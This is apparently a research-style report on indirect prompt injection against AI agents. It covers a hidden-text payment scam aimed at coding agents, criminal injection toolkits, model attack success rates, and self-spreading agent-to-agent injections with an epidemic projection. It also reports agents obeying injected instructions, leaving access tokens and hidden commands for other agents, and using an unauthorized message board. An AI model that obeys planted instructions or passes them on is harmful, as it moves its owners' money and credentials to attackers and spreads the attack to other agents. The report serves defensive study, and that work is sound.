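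Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes the best-documented attempt to steal money from agents. The attacker built a fake documentation site for a Python package and filled it with search keywords, so that a coding agent looking for help might find it. Hidden text presented a $3 payment as a routine step to fix an error. The attacker also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

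Zscaler built a test agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second campaign promoted a fake copy of a cryptocurrency site. None of the 26 models trusted the copy when they could compare it with the real site, but two accepted it when they could not.

The $3 scam also accepted cryptocurrency, and transfers to the attacker's account are public. Zscaler found payments to the account, but they were larger than the scam requested, and Zscaler thought they might come from earlier attacks. This suggests that no agent had paid in cryptocurrency by then, though some may have paid by card. The site also showed the same offer to human visitors, so even a matching payment would not prove that an agent had made it. The attacker would need more than 300 payments of $3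 to make $1,000.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler reported no such losses. The only payments it confirmed were made in a sandbox with no real money, although it described those results as "measurable real-world impact". People who use such databases to count incidents may therefore mistake a laboratory test for a theft.

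### Injection tools for sale

Criminals are at least trying to sell such attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, also from July 2026, describes tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The tools are advertised on closed criminal forums from about $150 a month. The calendar tool is particularly convenient for attackers because an invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may then read it.

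Proofpoint considers these tools experimental and doubts that one of the PDF tricks would work as intended. The tools are advertised for sale, but Proofpoint gives no number of buyers or victims. The price is also well below the $500 to $1,000 a month that criminals pay for Atomic Stealer, the password-stealing malware in the ClawHub campaign. The lower price is weak evidence for Proofpoint's explanation that most criminals have little reason to switch to attacking agents while deceiving people still works so well.

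*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered these tools in August. Its evidence is Proofpoint's July research, so the article doesn't show that criminal use had grown since July.

### What web searches miss

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that forbid automated copying, which excludes most social media. Google has said it will study social media separately. Common Crawl also can't include private email, shared documents or calendars, which are the targets of three of the four tools that Proofpoint describes. An AI office assistant may read all of these every day, so the small amount of hostile text on public pages is a poor measure of its risk.

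Even on public pages, these searches miss instructions inside images and will often miss text in other languages or text with disguised letters. A phrase search could also easily have missed the $3 payment scam, the page most clearly designed to take money from coding agents, because it presented its demand as ordinary technical advice.

Some pages assemble the hidden text only after a browser opens them, so a search of their saved code would miss any text not yet decoded. The scam advertisement that Unit 42 found did this for some of its 24 injection attempts, with a delay meant to outlast automated scans.

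A site can also show different pages to different visitors. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could recognise a particular company's agent and send a hostile page only to that agent. Common Crawl would receive a harmless one, so the search would count the site as clean.

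## How often current models obey injected text

Text planted on GitHub or the web has no effect unless an agent reads and obeys it. In most of the results Anthropic and OpenAI published between June and October 2026, their models obeyed less than 4% of injected instructions. The security company PromptArmor has since measured a rate of 10% for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2. Multiplying such a rate by the number of agents that read the text gives an average number of victims, but a single attack could have far more or far fewer, because copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same text.

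### Results for the leading models

Testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the injected instruction. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had discovered. The attacks included attempts to steal data and install ransomware.

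| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

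PromptArmor labels these results k=5, which normally means five attempts at each test. The percentages are all consistent with 210 results per model, which would mean Gemini 4 Carbon failed five times and Fable 5.2 failed 21 times. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 is well within the margin of error. PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates against leading models, so the tests are meant to be hard.

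Anthropic's models do much better on a benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and uses 1,130 attacks that work across many situations. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. The figures for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

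Anthropic has released several models since Opus 5 and describes each in a system card, a document of test results. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, calls Mythos 5.1 Anthropic's most robust model to date on this benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes the slightly stronger claim that the model is more resistant than Opus 5.

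OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. In August, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. In October, OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, compared with 0.01% for direct attacks.

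For coding agents, the most useful results come from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks based on what has worked. VentureBeat reports that Shade succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards. Digital Applied (2026) gives 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. It compares this figure with the 2.09% for Opus 4.8, so both presumably include safeguards.

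Agents that browse the web have improved even more. Across 129 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat's headline figure for the Opus 4.8 browser agent was 31% before safeguards. Part of that fall may come from comparing a protected agent with an unprotected one. And if each scenario counts as one result, 129 without a failure still allow a true rate of about 2%:

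3 ÷ 129 ≈ 2.3%

### Why old attacks understate the risk

A model's failure rate can vary widely between tests. Opus 5 failed 0% of the time in the browser test, 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark with 15 attempts, and 10.0% in PromptArmor's test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests and 33.3% in PromptArmor's.

The tests differ in their tasks, the number of attempts they allow, and how familiar their attacks are to the models. Companies train their models on known attacks, so a fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist with each new model, even if attackers' newest methods still work. Anthropic moved to the current Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored almost perfectly on the previous one. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports the same problem with commonly used tests. A perfect score on an old test may therefore show only that a model has learned to resist those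 particular attacks, as Ye and colleagues suspect of most current defences.

OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to invent attacks through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red produces new attacks far faster than people can, but OpenAI also uses it to make its models more robust. The 0.05% success rate for direct attacks was measured with attacks that GPT-Red wrote, so it may partly reflect the models' training against GPT-Red in particular.

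Even the ranking of models depends on which attacks are used. In OpenAI's indirect-injection tests, Luna was slightly more resistant than Sol or Terra. When Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks from GitHub, Luna was the only one of five models that obeyed any of them.

Gray Swan also pays people to find new attack methods. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models. Such a contest shows what a skilled attacker could do better than any fixed list of attacks does, though most attackers on GitHub and the web have so far been much less skilled than the winners are likely to be.

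Newer attacks may not fully explain PromptArmor's higher rates. Its tasks are also long, and an injected instruction may look more like a normal part of the work after an agent has read twenty documents. Developers who give a coding agent a large job also have it work through a long task, so PromptArmor's results may apply to them better than results from a short test, even though its tasks are office work.

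### One attempt or two hundred

Attackers can often try more than once, so the table compares single and repeated attempts. The results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The last column shows the chance that at least one of n attempts would succeed if the attempts were independent and each had a chance p of success, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

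| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker greatly, but less than the formula predicts. If attempts were independent, the success rate against Opus 4.6 would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries rather than 200. Attacks probably succeeded almost immediately in some scenarios and failed through all 200 attempts in others. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%, a much smaller proportional reduction than for single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding. In a restricted coding environment, all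 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed even without safeguards.

Text injected into a popular README gets roughly one attempt at each agent that reads it, because the attacker can't rewrite it for each agent that refuses. A success rate after 200 attempts therefore greatly overstates the share of those agents it would affect. Strangers can attack a triage agent repeatedly, so the rate after many attempts is the better guide for that kind of agent.

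An agent's memory can also give injected text more chances to be obeyed. Willison (2025) quotes the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who point out that an agent's summary of a conversation may include the injection. The agent could then read the instruction again in later work, after it has closed the page.

The attacker may also have tested hundreds of texts in private and published only the best, as Pezo noted about package descriptions. The published text still gets one attempt per reader, but it may be much more likely to succeed than the average single attempt in a laboratory. It will probably succeed less often than it did in the attacker's tests, because real users have other files, tasks and settings.

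### From a success rate to a number of victims

Suppose 1,000 agents read a planted text and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of obeying it. The expected number of victims is

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

With a million readers, it is

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

A model that resists 99.9% of attacks is safe enough for most individual users, but if a million agents running such models read the same injected text, a thousand would obey it on average.

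Agents running the same model don't respond independently, so the number that obey any one injected text may be far from the expected number. If they did respond independently, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of obeying, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 agents obeyed. Among a million agents, the number that obeyed would almost always fall between 900 and 1,100.

### When copies of a model respond alike

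An average of one in 1,000 can arise in very different ways. The table shows three, each with a million readers and an expected 1,000 victims.

| How agents respond | Chance that a text has victims | Victims if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own one-in-1,000 chance | Almost 100% | About 1,000 |
| 2% of texts work, each on 5% of agents | 2% | About 50,000 |
| One text in 1,000 works, on every agent | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

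In the last case, 999 out of 1,000 attacks fail, and a company that had seen only those failures would think its agents were immune.

The Cline case suggests that a particular attack can succeed far more often than the average. Khan's hostile title worked every time on a copy of Cline's project, with an agent running Opus 4.5. In Gray Swan's test, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, across many attacks and situations. In Friendly Fire, an attack written for one Claude model also worked unchanged on three other models, including one from OpenAI.

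Ordinary users' agents are less alike than the agents in those controlled conditions. Models generate text partly at random, so even identical agents sometimes give different answers. Users' tasks also differ. One user may have asked for a summary of a project and another for a new feature, and a planted sentence that fits one task can look absurd in the other. The true pattern is therefore probably closer to the table's middle row than to the last. Triage agents that many projects set up from the same template would be the most alike, because they all do the same job on the same kind of text.

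When agents tend to fall for the same texts, attackers gain more from testing in private first. If one text in 1,000 works on every agent, an attacker who publishes a text at random will almost certainly fail. An attacker who first tests 1,000 texts has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and could then expect it to succeed on most of the agents that read it. A benchmark's average success rate can therefore understate the risk from a published text, because the average includes texts the attacker would have discarded.

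Correlation between agents also helps defenders once they know about an attack, because a company can update one classifier and protect every agent that relies on it. This is much faster than waiting for a million users to install a fix. An attack that works on thousands of agents is also easier to notice than one that affects three. The number of victims would depend heavily on how long the injected text worked before someone reported it.

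### Limiting what an obedient agent can do

An agent that obeys an injected instruction can do only what its tools and credentials allow. Limiting these therefore protects the agent's owner even from new attacks, while training and classifiers help only if the model or classifier recognises the attack or the action it leads to.

Isolation keeps the agent in a container or on a separate machine, away from the owner's other files and passwords. It takes time to set up, and a badly chosen container can stop the agent from running the project. It also doesn't protect the project itself. The agent has to edit the code, so an attacker could get it to add a malicious line that leaves the container with the finished work.

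Narrow credentials reduce what an agent can give away. An agent that fixes bugs in one project needs access to that project for an hour or two, and a key that expires at the end of the day is of little use to a thief a week later. The main drawback is the administrative work, since someone has to decide what each agent needs and issue a new key when those needs change.

Restricting network access makes stolen data harder to send out. An agent with no connection can't post a password to a stranger's server, but it also can't download packages or look up documentation. Most companies would probably want a list of permitted sites instead. The list has to be short, because the agent could leak a password through any permitted site where it can post text, such as GitHub.

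Human approval works best for rare and serious actions, such as publishing a new release. It is a weak safeguard for everyday commands, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous one. Some attacks give the user no chance to object. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection send out data without any user action.

Another approach is to keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. In one such design, a planning model sees only the user's request and decides on the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns an answer in a fixed form. An ordinary program then carries out the planned steps. If the agent triages bug reports, the answer could be limited to one of five labels. A malicious report might get the wrong label, but it could not make the program run a command, because that is not one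 of the five labels.

The protection comes from the ordinary program, which accepts only the five labels however badly the second model fails. Schneier and Raghavan object that using separate models only doubles the attack surface, and they are right that an attacker can fool the second model too.

This design mainly suits narrow jobs. A programmer who asks an agent to fix the bug described in a report wants the report to influence what the agent does next. Most people who ask an agent to follow an installation guide want the guide to do the same. The more freely untrusted text can shape the plan, the less protection the separation gives, but strict separation would rule out much of what makes coding agents useful.

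Companies usually combine several defences. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft combines strengthened system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), spotlighting (a technique that sets untrusted text apart) and a detection service called Prompt Shields. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, has made the strongest public claim for combining defences. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him as saying that the attack success rate falls to about zero when Opus 5 runs with prompt-injection probes and auto mode. Friendly Fire got past auto mode a few weeks before Opus 5 came out, but on older models.

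### Is the problem going away?

Anthropic has good evidence that its models' resistance to prompt injection is improving rapidly. On the current Gray Swan benchmark, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In coding, the success rate of adaptive attackers fell by a factor of five between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists prompt-injection resistance as the model's largest improvement in agent safety, across coding, browsing and computer use. Eight months earlier, attackers' success rate against Opus 4.5 was 33.6% after ten attempts on the older benchmark, though the model still did better than its rivals.

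Sceptics question whether the rate can ever reach zero. Schneier and Raghavan write, "Security requires boundaries, but LLMs dissolve boundaries," and add that attackers can imitate any tags developers use to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Google's security team also holds that no one can solve prompt injection once and then forget it. OpenAI, which reports some of the lowest rates, acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

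The developers describe how fast the rate at which models obey injected text is falling, and the sceptics deny that it will reach zero, so both can be right. A low rate may be enough for someone who uses an agent on a few trusted projects, but it is not enough for the maintainer of a popular package, who can expect determined attackers and whose stolen credentials could affect everyone who installs it.

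Progress is also less even than Anthropic's results suggest. In PromptArmor's test, Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5, which is several months older. Grok improved from 91.4% to 33.3% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, while Moonshot's Kimi worsened from 31.4% to 50.0% between K3 and K3.1 Pro. The average across the 21 models that PromptArmor tested first was 34.9%. People choose models for price and ability as well as safety, so text planted for any passing agent will reach many that resist injection less well than the leading models.

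The number of agents that read injected text matters as much as the rate at which they obey it. If models obey it one-fifth as often but five times as many agents read it, the expected number of victims stays the same. Amplifying's count of public pull requests marked by Claude Code grew a hundredfold in a year. Pull requests are a poor measure of how much agents read, but the growth suggests that agents' exposure to outside text may be increasing at least as fast as their resistance to injected instructions.

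## A projection of injections that spread from agent to agent

An agent that obeys a planted text may also pass it on to other agents, so the text can spread beyond those that read the original page or package. Researchers have demonstrated such self-spreading injections in laboratories since 2024, and one team has projected that an outbreak could reach almost all of 40,000 OpenClaw agents. The projection depends on guesses about how often agents interact and how quickly someone removes the injection from them.

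### From email assistants to OpenClaw

Greshake and colleagues described worm-like injections in 2023. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated one in 2024 and called it Morris II, after a computer worm from 1988. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarizes the attack as one in which an email assistant that retrieved the hostile message leaked data and forwarded the message to the next assistant. Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection spread text between the agents of a single system.

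People also use the word "worm" for malware. The ChainDrop worm on npm was ordinary malware, and *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a prototype of malware that uses AI to spread. A self-spreading injection, by contrast, is just text, and it spreads only if agents follow it.

### What AgentWorm tested

The most detailed test is in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in March 2026 under the name ClawWorm. They ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network and counted a trial as a success only if the injected text survived a restart of the agent and got the agent both to carry out a harmful task and to pass the text on. They tried three routes (a web page, a skill and a direct message) and three harmful tasks on each of five models, with 50 trials per combination, or 2,250 in total.

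| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

The attack succeeded in 63% of trials across all models. Skills were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. An adapted attack succeeded in 57% of trials with Minimax-M2.5 on Hermes Agent, a separate product that scans skills before installing them.

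Unlike a planted README, an infected agent could keep trying to persuade its target, making three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each without the attacker's help. Some agents refused the harmful task but still passed the text on, which is why the last column is higher than the success rate.

Zhang and colleagues then followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages, which became less effective as each model reworded them. These results show that a text can keep passing from agent to agent, but an outbreak also requires each agent to infect several others. Zhang and colleagues relied on a mathematical model to examine that wider spread.

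### How the epidemic model works

In the model, spread continues if each affected agent infects more than one other, on average, before someone cleans it. The population is 40,000 active OpenClaw agents, a figure from the project's own telemetry in April 2026. Every agent has five contacts per cycle, and the chance of infecting an uninfected contact is the success rate from the tests:

new infections per cycle = contacts × success rate

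While most other agents are still uninfected, this gives 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. In each cycle, someone also cleans 5% of infected agents (slow cleaning) or 50% (fast cleaning). A cleaned agent can catch the injection again, so the outbreak settles at the level where new infections equal cleanings.

| Success rate | New infections per cycle | Final share infected, slow cleaning | Final share infected, fast cleaning |
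|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 4.2 | 97% | 58% |
| 56% | 2.8 | 96% | 48% |
| 40% | 2.0 | 95% | 37% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 87% | dies out |
| 2% | 0.1 | 46% | dies out |
| 1% | 0.05 | dies out | dies out |

The last three rows apply the same formula to lower success rates than those in the tests. With five contacts, the outbreak dies out if the success rate is below about 1% with slow cleaning or 20% with fast cleaning.

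With slow cleaning, halving the success rate from 84% to about 40% barely changes the final share. It does slow the outbreak, and very low rates slow it far more. An outbreak that began with one agent would need about seven cycles to reach half its final size at a success rate of 84%, but about 220 at 2%.

The number of contacts matters as much as the success rate, because the model multiplies the two. With fast cleaning and the average success rate of 63%, the outbreak dies out at one contact per cycle but survives at two. Population size hardly affects the share infected, and at the highest success rate, doubling the population would add less than one cycle to the time the outbreak takes.

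### Do the reproduction numbers agree?

Zhang and colleagues use the symbol R₀, the usual name for an epidemic's reproduction number, for two different quantities. One is the number of new infections per cycle, from 2.0 to 4.2. The other compares the rate of spread with the rate of cleaning and ranges from 21 to 32. The numbers are consistent, since the larger ones follow from the smaller ones with slow cleaning:

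ln(1 + 2.0) ÷ −ln(1 − 0.05) ≈ 21

ln(1 + 4.2) ÷ −ln(1 − 0.05) ≈ 32

The logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates. With fast cleaning, the same calculation gives only 1.6 to 2.4. The rule that an outbreak grows if R₀ is above one strictly applies to this comparison of infection with cleaning. Two new infections per cycle would not sustain an outbreak if someone cleaned 70% of infected agents each cycle.

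The paper's two estimates of speed do not agree so well. It says that agents running Minimax-M2.5 would reach near-total infection in about five cycles, and later gives seven to eight. If one agent starts the outbreak and nobody cleans anything, the number infected after five cycles is at most

(1 + 4.2)⁵ ≈ 3,800

That is less than a tenth of 40,000, so seven to eight cycles is the better figure.

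### Do agents really meet this often?

Zhang and colleagues call five contacts per cycle conservative, but they give no measurement to support this and don't say how long a cycle lasts. An agent in a busy group chat might meet five others in an hour, while one that only manages its owner's calendar might never meet any. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, note that such personal assistants are designed for a single trusted operator, although people also put them in group channels. Most coding agents probably rarely talk directly with strangers' agents and are more likely to meet them through shared files, issues and packages.

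The model also assumes that contacts are random. In practice, an agent probably communicates mostly with the same few others, and once it has infected them, it can't spread the injection further. In the extreme case of 40,000 agents in closed groups of six, one infected agent could infect at most five others. Real networks also have hubs, such as a large public channel or an agent that belongs to many groups, and an outbreak that reached one could grow faster than the model predicts. Assuming random contact probably overstates the total reach, but nobody can say by how much without knowing which agents communicate with each other.

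Agents sometimes meet in large numbers without anyone planning it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood into OpenAI agents that had used an unauthorized message board with about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wu and colleagues also found that two supposedly separate containers in the default setup of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, could exchange data. They describe how unsafe behaviour might spread between agents as an epidemic, but say they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining outbreak.

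### Would newer models obey as often?

None of the five models in the AgentWorm tests came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In PromptArmor's later test, the best models from those companies followed 2% to 10% of injections, although Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed half. The tests differ too much to substitute PromptArmor's rates for AgentWorm's, but PromptArmor's results suggest that an ecosystem running the leading models would be closer to the lower rows of the projection, where whether an outbreak survives depends on the speed of cleaning.

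While training GPT-5.6 against automated attacks in June, OpenAI discovered that GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 were vulnerable to prompt injections that spread themselves, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the company's disclosure to September 25. OpenAI now trains models against attacks that try to copy themselves, and expects future releases to resist them better. It had already reported a sixfold drop in failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest benchmark of direct injections, but that benchmark does not test indirect injections, such as text from another agent's email or file.

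Agents that never obeyed the injection would also limit an outbreak. If they made up four-fifths of the 40,000 agents, at most 8,000 could be infected. The injection could still keep circulating among those 8,000 if cleaning were slow.

### How fast would someone clean them?

The agents in the AgentWorm tests did not remove the injected text themselves. In a separate set of 90 trials, the text was still in place after five restarts every time. Cleaning therefore depends on people, and the model's two cleaning rates are assumptions about how attentive they are. At a cleaning rate of 5% per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, which is 20 hours if a cycle lasts an hour and 20 days if it lasts a day.

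The model probably underestimates organised defenders. In the model, people clean agents one by one, and each cleaned agent can be reinfected, but an update to OpenClaw or a filter on a messaging platform could protect thousands of agents at once. The web-page and skill routes also depended on a particular page or skill, and if its host removed it, new infections by that route would stop, though infected agents would stay infected. Direct messages don't depend on a single page or skill, but that route weakened fastest. A lasting infection of 95% of agents therefore seems unlikely, even if the early growth were as fast as projected.

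Defenders might still be too late to prevent a large outbreak. Zha and Wang found that the speed of spread depended mainly on how often agents start scheduled work. If they did so every half hour, eight cycles would take four hours, half the time that Cline's unauthorized release stayed online.

### What stopped AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues also tested defences on four of the five models. Written warnings in the agent's instructions lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Restricting which commands the agent could run stopped the harmful tasks, but the injected text kept spreading through agents that showed no other sign of infection. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack's headline success rate of zero against this defence is therefore misleading.

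OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, because the agent's changes to its settings disappeared at the end of each session. But few people seem to use it. None of the 82 readable configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub turned it on. Only 14 of the files came from active deployments, and another 36 were users' backups. People who publish their settings may also be less careful than those who don't. The sample shows that many users leave the sandbox off, but it can't establish the share among all 40,000 agents.

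Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to be slower than their tests suggest, because busy channels would distract agents from the hostile text and people might notice strange requests. They want OpenClaw to turn the sandbox on by default. That would probably help more than asking thousands of users to change a setting, though some would turn it off if it kept their agents from useful work.

### Spread across platforms

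A May 2026 study by Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent products, which they did not name because the developers were still working on fixes. In each product, a single message infected a chain of three agents with no further human action. Another chain of three crossed from one product to another through a shared messaging channel. An attacker may therefore not need a separate message for each product.

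The study gives less information about how often this happens. It reports 100% obedience for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not the number of trials, and both models are old and small. A chain of three also doesn't show that an outbreak would grow.

Zha and Wang propose a defence that works outside the model, in the software around the agent. This software labels text from untrusted sources, along with anything the agent writes after reading it, and blocks labelled text from being loaded back into an agent that still has powerful tools. An agent that has just read outside text also loses permission for high-risk actions, such as messaging other agents, until it starts afresh, passes an outside check or gets explicit approval. Its core settings stay locked, and its free-form notes can't become trusted memory.

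Zha and Wang prove that no injection can keep spreading under these rules, assuming that the software catches every relevant read and every risky action and that its labels survive across sessions. Given those assumptions, the result is not surprising, because an agent that can't send messages after reading hostile text can't pass it on. But it is hard to keep such an agent useful. An email assistant has to read a stranger's message before it can answer, so under a strict version of the rules almost every reply would need approval. Zha and Wang say that the defence blocked all their attacks without disrupting normal work, but they tested it on only one of the three products and have not published measurements of its effect on normal work.

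### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

There is no confirmed outbreak of a self-spreading injection in real use. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI found no sign of one in any real incident. In *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*, 杨 (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that they published the finding because the type of attack was new, not because it had already happened. A small outbreak could go unnoticed, since an infected agent may do nothing unusual except send a few extra messages.

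Some real events come close. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent left an access token and instructions for other agents, and hid commands in a GitHub issue that named Claude Code and Cursor. Later agents, including one from OpenAI, found and used the first agent's notes, according to The Next Web. The text passed from agent to agent on a public site, but there is no indication that it included instructions to copy it.

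Two of the ClawHub skills contained instructions for agents to spread a message, but there is no public evidence that the message travelled from one agent to the next.
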